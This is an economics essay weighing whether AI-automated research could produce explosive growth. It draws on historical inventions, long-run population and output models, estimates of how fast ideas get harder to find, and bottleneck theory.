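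The surge ended after about ten years. Growth in US output per hour roughly halved after 2005, although the internet and smartphones kept spreading. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, thinks this disappointment deserves as much attention as the story of the dynamo. Electricity's history gives people reason to wait for delayed gains, but the gains can also be brief, as they were with computers. A series of level effects would produce such a surge and decline if the largest ones arrived close together.

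Of the five, computers are the most plausible example of a method of invention. Scientists use them to simulate the climate and assemble genomes, and engineers could not design a modern chip without them. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) found that information technology improved faster than electrification and led to more innovation, although electrification spread more widely. Yet US growth has not sped up, as Jones noted when discussing research tools in general.

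### The five cases compared

| Invention | Task it took over | What people still did | Delay before a clear effect | Size of the effect | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Copying text | Writing, editing, translating | Up to a century, in cities | Cities about a fifth larger by 1600; no trace in national income | Cheaper access to knowledge |
| Cotton gin | Removing seeds | Planting and picking, mostly by enslaved people | Under ten years | Cotton output up more than a thousandfold by 1860 | None |
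| Steam | Supplying power | Designing and operating machines | About 80 years | At most 0.41 points of growth a year | A new problem for physicists |
| Electricity | Distributing power in factories | Redesigning factories, operating machines | About 40 years | A surge in US factories in the 1920s; electricity's share disputed | Company laboratories |
| Computers | Calculating, storing and sorting | Choosing problems, using the results | About 25 years from the first microprocessor | 0.68 points a year, then 1.79 | A tool in almost every science |

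The delays for steam, electricity and computers appear to get shorter, but this trend is an unreliable guide to AI because the delays depend on the dates one chooses. Counting from the first electronic computers in the 1940s, the delay before the surge of the 1990s was about 50 years, longer than electricity's. If one includes the contribution that Crafts found before 1990, the delay was much shorter than 25 years. The cotton gin had almost no delay, because it fitted into work that planters already knew how to organise. How much users have to reorganise their work is probably a better guide to the delay than the date of the invention.

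The dates of famous inventions are also a poor guide to when growth was fast. Krugman notes that the great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that productivity growth tended to be lower in the main eras of electricity and information technology than at other times.

The five cases are still good evidence for the continuity view, because none of them resembles explosive growth. They suggest that even a technology as important as steam or the computer raises annual growth only temporarily, by a few tenths of a percentage point, or a point or two at most.

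These five inventions cannot directly test the break view, because people remained the inventors in every case. In two cases, machines took over a task within research, when presses replaced scribes and electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Researchers then spent their time on the remaining tasks, and research still depended on how many researchers there were. The model by Aghion, Jones and Jones predicts the same result until machines can do every essential research task, which no invention has yet made possible. History so far would therefore look the same whether the break view was right or wrong.

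## Whether growth has broken its pattern before

Economic growth is far faster today than it was a thousand years ago, but no single invention of the last two centuries raised the growth rate permanently. The case for expecting another acceleration therefore looks stronger over the past thousand years than over the past two hundred.

Jones points out that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year over the last 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. The growth rate hardly changed even as electricity, cars and computers arrived.

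Over thousands of years, growth rose from almost nothing. This longer record mostly counts people, because until about 1800 most of them lived close to subsistence, and the world economy grew mainly by adding more. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives figures from which one can work out how quickly world population was doubling:

| Period | Growth a year | Time to double |
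|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1700–1750 | 0.33% | about 210 years |
| 1900–1920 | 0.83% | about 83 years |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | about 34 years |

The US record begins after much of this acceleration had happened. A forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous century's growth would have expected world population to keep growing by about 0.1% a year. By the 1960s it was growing about 18 times as fast.

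### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every farmer can copy the design of a plough, for example, even though two farmers can't use the same plough at the same time.

His model adds two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births only just replace deaths. Better technology therefore leads to more people, who are no richer than before. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology lets the world support about 3% more people. The second assumption is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast. Together these give

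growth rate of population = k × P

where P is population and k is a constant. Each doubling of population takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and population becomes infinite after 2,000 years.

Kremer fitted this equation to population estimates going back a million years. The fitted growth rate was about 0.5% a year for each billion people. Population size explained 92% of the variation in growth rates when he counted every period equally, and 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

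In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For the 2020 population of almost 8 billion, Kremer's equation would have put growth at about 4%.

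Kremer's explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaced it and incomes rose. Richer parents then had fewer children, and more output no longer led to more inventors. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates this break to about 1880 and describes growth as roughly constant since about 1900. If this explanation is right, machines that do research could restart the acceleration.

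The simple model assumes that β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. In Kremer's more general version, the population P grows at a rate proportional to P raised to the power λ − β × (land's share of output). With λ at 1, β at 3 and land's share at one third, that power is zero, and growth would never have accelerated. But Kremer considers one third a generous estimate. If people can also accumulate tools and buildings, land's share might be 0.1, which makes the power 0.7, and growth accelerates. So a β of 3 fits the long record if land, the one input people couldn't increase, had a fairly small share of output.

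### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer also had a test that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas separated five regions that had until then had similar technology. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced fastest. His figures for about 1500, when European ships restored contact, are:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (million) | People per km² |
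|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers that the Tasmanians lacked. Archaeological evidence suggests that the Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the skill. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions that stayed inhabited would have had only a 1-in-24 chance of ranking in this order.

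This is probably Kremer's best evidence, because these regions couldn't copy each other's inventions. But there are only five cases, and a large region has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the regions' order more easily than their population densities. When he set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate in the table.

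### Sudden jumps or a smooth curve

In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises continuously. Hanson (2000) instead fitted the record of world output with three periods of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the first period and about every 900 years in the second. In his model, the doubling time for the third is about 6 years, but the world economy has never sustained that rate. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Hanson's model attributes the slower growth to a shift from farming to industry that is still incomplete.

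Each of Hanson's periods grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every week or two. He took this as a weak suggestion that a new period might begin within a century. The extrapolation is indeed weak, because it uses only two transitions.

Roodman went back to a continuous curve but allowed for chance. He used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and in an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he gave the core of his model as

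growth rate of output = s × Y^B

where Y is output and s is a constant. With B at zero, growth is steady. With any B above zero it accelerates, and output becomes infinite at some date. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He then added random shocks that carry forward, since a plague leaves a smaller economy to grow from. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

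Roodman's equation projects infinite output in 2047, which he takes to mean that it leaves out something that will matter by then. For example, new ideas take time to spread, and that alone keeps output finite. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and the economy collapses. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run and might spike or plunge. If the old pattern continues, he expects another explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI.

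There are two more reasons not to rely on the date. The equation has no separate term for population, so it can't reflect that births stopped following income, which ended the acceleration in Kremer's account. It also fits the last two centuries badly. Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicted. If the curve had the right shape, the forecasts would be too high or too low more or less at random. Roodman accepts that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

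### How much of the early record is guesswork

Kremer took most of his population figures for years before 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's numbers, and Hanson used DeLong's. DeLong filled a long gap in the income data by assuming that income and population growth were related as they had been between about 1850 and 1950, so for those centuries the income series is largely derived from the population series. The agreement among these studies is therefore not independent confirmation.

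Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones compiled their population atlas. For Burma, they cite only a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but they give figures back to 400 BC. They gave 35% of countries exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They sometimes estimated a population from what they thought the economy could feed, so those estimates are poor evidence about that economy. Guinnane considers any statistical result based on the atlas unreliable.

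Kremer partly anticipated this in 1993. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which would hide his pattern. Guinnane would reply that the errors aren't random, since McEvedy and Jones rounded heavily and believed that population had grown at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. But a bias towards constant growth would also tend to hide an acceleration.

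Population has clearly grown much faster in modern times than in ancient times, but whether growth was already speeding up between the invention of farming and about 1500, as Kremer's model requires, depends largely on a guess about world population in the year 1. McEvedy and Jones put it at 170 million, and defended the figure partly on the grounds that it fitted the kind of curve they expected. On their numbers, growth between the years 1 and 1500 was about 60% faster than in the 10,000 years before. Kremer also reprints estimates by John Durand, whose ranges have midpoints of 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those midpoints, growth between the years 1 and 1500 was slightly slower than before.

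### Did the Industrial Revolution have causes of its own?

In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel reports fitting a version of Roodman's equation to population figures up to 1700. He found an exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, which is compatible with steady growth and doesn't support Kremer's value of 1. He adds that the data are too poor for this result to prove much.

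Garfinkel gives about equal weight to the idea that growth changed because societies changed. Foragers who keep moving can't build up much property, whereas farmers can clear land and breed animals. Before industry, farming was most of the economy, hardly anyone had an education, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argued that expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that England had cheap coal to run them.

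Unlike Kremer's model, an account like Allen's can explain why industry began in England even though China had far more people. Kremer didn't intend his model to explain differences between countries, which he attributed to their institutions. He applied it to the world as a whole because ideas spread between countries.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that whether B equals 1 matters less than whether it is above zero, since any positive value leads to runaway growth. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he pointed out that past episodes don't rule out another one, as Hanson's forecast illustrates. Another participant objected to Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial economies, arguing that if many separate things drive growth, they should change at different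 times and produce gradual acceleration, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed together, but he never found historians' explanations of why quite satisfying.

The dispute matters for predicting how AI will affect growth. If growth accelerated because there were more people to have ideas, adding millions of artificial researchers should speed it up again. They might achieve much less if it accelerated because of English wages, coal and new institutions. Kremer's isolated regions support the first explanation, at least for early technology, but the smooth curves fit poorly around 1820, which is a reason to give the second some weight too.

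DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, endorses the statistician Cosma Shalizi's view that the great break already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and doubts that we will see another change as profound and as fast. Whether or not growth has followed a smooth curve, its rate has risen enormously at least once, so 2% is not a natural limit.

### Two explanations of the steady 2%

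In one of Jones's two readings of the US record, new technologies don't raise the growth rate. If so, AI would make people richer at about the usual speed, as electricity did.

On the second reading, growth would have slowed without the new technologies. Ideas were getting harder to find all along, and electricity, engines and semiconductors each offset the drag on growth. AI might be the latest technology to keep growth at 2% for a while longer. Jones calls this pessimistic but possible.

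Research effort rose a lot while growth did not, which is evidence that something was offsetting the rising difficulty of research. The extra researchers might have been enough by themselves, so this doesn't show that the inventions were the offset. To separate the two effects, economists would need to know how fast the United States would have grown with the same researchers but without computers, and nobody can observe that.

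On the second reading, AI could work without growth speeding up. Jones credits 0.7 percentage points of growth to more schooling and a larger share of people at work, and neither can keep rising forever. If both stopped rising and AI added 0.7 points, growth would stay at 2% and AI would seem to have done nothing, although growth would have been 1.3% without it. Growth would fall below 2% if AI added less, and rise above it only if AI added more.

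Growth may also be steady for reasons that have little to do with how hard invention is. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii notes that standard theories produce steady growth only if the benefits inventors pass on to each other have almost exactly the right strength, and that detailed evidence doesn't support this. In his own theory, firms introduce a constant number of new goods each year, and steady growth depends on how the price and quantity of each good change afterwards.

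How much weight to give 150 years of steady growth depends on how one measures the period. Some participants in the discussion of Garfinkel's post suggested counting doublings of the economy instead of years. World population grew by only about 12% in the century before 1700, so the lack of acceleration then was weak evidence that growth would stay steady. US income per person has doubled more than four times since the 1870s, which is a much better reason to expect steady growth to continue.

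But people did all the research in those years, so the pattern is a much better guide to AI that still needs human researchers than to AI that replaces them. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate if machines can do every task, though he expects the tasks hardest to automate to delay the acceleration. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

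## Whether automated research can outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas

Automated research can accelerate growth only if the machines' research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. How hard this is depends on β, which differs greatly between computer chips, software and the economy as a whole.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If a field keeps improving by 5% a year but needs twice as many researchers to do so, its research productivity has halved.

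The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That number grew by about 35% a year for more than four decades, but by the end each doubling took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore rose by almost 7% a year. Dividing that rate by the 35% growth in transistors gives a β of 0.2.

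For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, while technology has improved by a little over 1.6% a year. This gives a β of 3.1. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, but β is lower for chips because each year of research produced a much larger improvement. With λ at 1, doubling all the research ever done on chips would multiply their density by 32, while doing the same for the whole economy would raise productivity by about 25%.

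Estimates for software lie between these two and centre on about 1. Researchers usually report them as r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. With λ at 1, r is simply 1/β. The estimates below come from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

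| Software | r | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.8 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.5 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.3 |

The margins of error are wide. For chess, r could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.12, and for language models from 1.07 to 3.21.

Economists also disagree about how fast AI software improves. Tadepalli collects four estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency at a fixed level of performance. The falling price of running openly available models implies a factor of 3.2. Studies of training give 2.7 for language models and 2.5 for image recognition. But the fourth estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 1.1.

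Research effort is hard to measure too. Tadepalli measures it by the growth in staff at AI laboratories, though many of those staff aren't researchers. The laboratories' computing power grew at least as fast, and if some of the progress came from running more experiments, adding researchers alone would achieve less than these estimates suggest. A β of about 1 for software is therefore much less certain than the 0.2 for chips.

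### Adding up the feedback loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use values like these to work out how much automation it would take for growth to explode. Their condition is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The share of tasks that machines do is f_Y in production, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each β is the difficulty of research in the corresponding field, and 1−α is labour's share of income, roughly two-thirds.

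To see where the condition comes from, suppose effective computing rises by 1%, through more chips, better chips or more efficient software. If machines do a fifth of hardware research, hardware research effort rises by 0.2%. With β_H at 0.2, that extra effort eventually makes chips 1% better, a gain as large as the original increase.

The software term works the same way. The production term counts the extra output from the machines, which pays for more chips. The last term counts the extra output from better technology in general. Dividing it by labour's share allows for the equipment that firms install as technology improves. If the four terms add up to more than 1%, each round is bigger than the one before.

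| What machines take over | Share of tasks needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 |
| Software and hardware research | about 17% | 0.167 / 1 + 0.167 / 0.2 = 1 |
| All research and production | about 13% | 0.134 × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) = 1 |
| Software research only | 100% | 1 / 1 = 1 |

Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold, and would fall short if β were slightly above 1. Automating all research outside software and hardware wouldn't be enough, because its term can't exceed about 0.48.

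These thresholds are surprisingly low, mostly because β for chips is only 0.2. If it were 1, the 13% in the table would be about 29%. The 0.2 figure may be too low for this purpose, because Bloom and colleagues measure effort by spending, and chip designers' computers became much better for the same money. If computers did 10% of the research tasks over those decades, true research effort grew by about 10% a year instead of 7%. β would then be about 0.3, and machines would have to do 30% of hardware research. Engineers may also be nearing the physical limits of current chip designs, which would raise β further.

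The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it is lower, the tasks left to people would hold back the rest, and automating 13% of tasks might start an acceleration that soon fades unless machines keep taking over new tasks. The length of each round of improvement also matters a great deal, because software can improve within weeks but a better chip has to be manufactured.

In a 2025 note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues estimated how likely each loop was to accelerate once AI had fully automated it. They put the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where robots would build the factories. They gave software and chip technology together about a 75% chance, and all three loops together about 90%.

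The combined figures are not much higher than the separate ones because the loops could fail for the same reason, for example if extra intelligence did little to help research. The note calls its methods rough and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, so these are informed guesses about what the technology would allow. Its estimate of r for chips started at 5, fell to 3 to count only human thinking, doubled to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and ended at about 4 after a further judgement about diminishing returns.

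### Whether AI research sustains its own acceleration today

A smaller loop operates within AI research even when computing power is fixed. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models do more research, which produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%.

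Suppose the three elasticities were 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.4% improvement, then 0.16%, and so on, adding about two-thirds to the original gain in total. If the product of the elasticities were above 1, each further improvement would be larger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In arguing for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that the improvements would be large enough for this to happen.

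Cunningham and colleagues give rough values for two of the links. They set the return to research effort at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, as have the laboratories' staff and computing power for experiments. They measure the effect on capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

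There is almost no evidence on the remaining link, from capabilities to research effort, so they calculate how strong it would need to be. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency has to lead to a doubling of research effort, which requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%.

They then compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on programmers' productivity wasn't clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

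Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop isn't currently strong enough to sustain itself. Still, at 9% a point, an improvement in algorithms leads to further improvement a little over half as large. In their model, this would eventually more than double the growth that comes from hiring people and buying computers.

The 9% may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. Research also needs experiments, so a fourfold gain in people's work produces a smaller gain in research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by only about 59%, or 3% a point.

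But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the link is getting stronger. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the average since early 2025 than about the effect of the newest models.

Even a loop that sustained itself might not change much outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities need to improve for the loop to continue. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at running a business. However, research that relies on narrow capabilities could also discover a general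 method, for example one that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

The loop could also stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model. If AI eliminates almost all the computation in one but can't improve the other, total efficiency only doubles. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop until AI could help with the other process. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

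### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models combine all research effort into a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can do the work of a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing).

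In this model, capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the same tasks, but research is held back by the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so its artificial researchers cover a wider range of work but do not grow in number.

Tadepalli combines the four efficiency estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year and puts the growth rate of research labour at 0.86. These are continuous rates, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold each year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for acceleration.

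The capability estimate starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share of research by more than two-thirds a year. This gives a return of 3.45, far above 1.

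That figure is less certain than its size suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI models, so their mix of lengths may differ from that of real research. If long projects take up a larger share of researchers' time than of METR's tests, each doubling automates less. Tadepalli's 95% range for the capability return is 0.60 to 8.22, so even this condition could fail.

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%. Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on which ranges one considers plausible, so it isn't the probability that an explosion will happen.

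An r of 1.07 would also produce a very gradual explosion. In the long run, the growth rate in this model rises by only about 5% each time cumulative research doubles. With an r of 0.99, the median across the draws for whichever limit is tighter, the growth rate falls by less than 1%. An economist would struggle for years to distinguish these two cases in the data, although the first leads to infinite growth in the model. With an r of 2, the growth rate would double each time cumulative research doubled.

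Whether an explosion occurs depends on the share of tasks machines do in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, but on how fast the share left to people is shrinking in Tadepalli's. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.61, so no fixed share short of 100% is enough. If AI took over 20% of research and then stopped, there would be no explosion in this model. AI never has to take over the last task, but the share left to people has to keep shrinking.

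### Computing power, experiments and data

To test an idea for training better models, a researcher usually has to train one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs. Tadepalli counts only the computing needed to run the artificial researchers, so the 49% figure leaves out the need for computing for experiments and training, which may be the most serious obstacle.

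How much a shortage of computing for experiments would limit automated research depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose the two are equally important and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research effort rises tenfold. At 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and at zero it doesn't rise at all. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from AI laboratories' spending, and their results ranged from almost zero to above 1.

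Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, experiments will need more computing power as those models grow. Erdil and Barnett expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop the software loop early.

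The same problem affects training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help larger models more. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which capabilities equal the amount of training computing multiplied by the smaller of that amount and the quality of the algorithms. If computing stays at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves them at 100.

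That would nearly rule out an explosion with fixed computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the finding. Companies were buying much more computing every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the researchers might look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many they would find.

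Data could also be a limit. Some of the progress that economists attribute to better algorithms comes from better training data. Filtering out poor text from the internet may help only once, but AI can also help create new exercises for models to learn from, which might supply data for much longer.

Companies can relieve some of these shortages with money. More capable models already bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. This loop is slower than improving software, and it depends on investors and electricity supplies. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a company's costs kept growing several times as fast as the economy, they would also eventually exceed what the economy could pay.

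### More agents with the same ideas

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He mainly objects that AI is best at improving one measure at a time, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers combine many improvements without letting one spoil another, and he thinks the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for most of the difficulty of finishing a leading model.

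Lambert also doubts that thousands of AI agents could work usefully on one problem. A researcher might get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Replacing that researcher with an AI manager wouldn't entirely solve this, because copies of the same model tend to suggest the same ideas.

In the idea production function, this is a claim about λ. The historical estimates of r are based on human researchers, who differ in training and opinions. If copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ is lower for AI, and r falls in proportion. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would drop below 1 if λ were just 7% lower for AI than for human researchers. This is probably the best argument in Lambert's essay, although a laboratory could reduce the duplication by using several models or telling its agents to try different approaches.

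Lambert's argument about research judgement is more open to revision. He wrote that intuition is what makes researchers valuable, but Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than its human researchers in 64% of the cases it tested. His final source of friction, that people will go on deciding which projects get expensive computing, would remain even if AI had excellent judgement. He thinks this would slow progress only slightly, but it makes people less likely to leave billions of dollars of computing running unsupervised.

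Fast progress wouldn't by itself refute Lambert. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay between an improvement in AI and its use in building the next system. In the simplest version, more computing or staff speeds up progress without changing whether the loop of AI improving AI is self-amplifying. That depends on how much of each gain reaches the next system compared with how much harder research has become. A laboratory could therefore advance very quickly even if its loop would die out when left to itself.

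The delay also limits how fast an explosion could be. If each gain produces another 1.5 times as large six months later, the extra progress takes at least ten months to double, however much research the laboratory does in between. The amplification may also be temporary, because research within one approach gets harder as researchers use up its possibilities. Lambert similarly says that AI may be superb at refining current methods without finding the new ones that the next stage needs.

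Burtsev adds a possibility in the other direction. Suppose that for each unit of improvement, two laboratories each get back 0.6 from their own loop and 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined return is 1.1, above the 1 needed to keep improvement going. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

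### The number that would change the answer most

The rate at which AI software becomes more efficient matters more than any other quantity in these models. Tadepalli estimates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

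The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is just as sensitive to it. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the estimates they list run from 1.5 to 10 times. Keeping their other values the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
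| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% from Anthropic's engineers would be enough for the loop to be sustaining itself already, but with the lowest it would be far too little. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because the highest covers everything that goes into a model and the lowest covers only the initial training of small models. But they are far enough apart that nobody should be confident about which side of the threshold AI research is on.

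Better efficiency figures still wouldn't show how far thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out by randomly varying the staff and computing power they give research teams, or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

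## Whether tasks that AI cannot do would hold growth back

An AI laboratory that can't get enough computing power for experiments has a bottleneck, an essential step that slows down all the others. The whole economy could have the same problem. Machines may do some kinds of work badly for decades, and if that work is essential, it will limit total output no matter how good machines become at the rest.

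Economists call such a task a weak link. Kremer named his 1993 theory of weak links after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 these rubber seals became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the leak destroyed the shuttle no matter how good its other parts were. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the theory to AI and suggests that land, natural resources and slow organisational and political change could all be weak links. Jones sees the people who still have to decide what to calculate as a weak link in research that uses computers.

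### What unlimited cognitive work would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of total costs today, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the gain is finite. For example, an airline with free and perfect booking software could fill every seat but couldn't carry more passengers than its planes hold. If σ is 1 or more, infinite productivity at a single task makes output infinite.

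Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by only about 2%.

Their other example is cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of US income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 18% to 19%. With σ at 0.75, output would be 3.4 times as large. The formula gives these multiples of today's output:

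| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour (33%) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything (50%) | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
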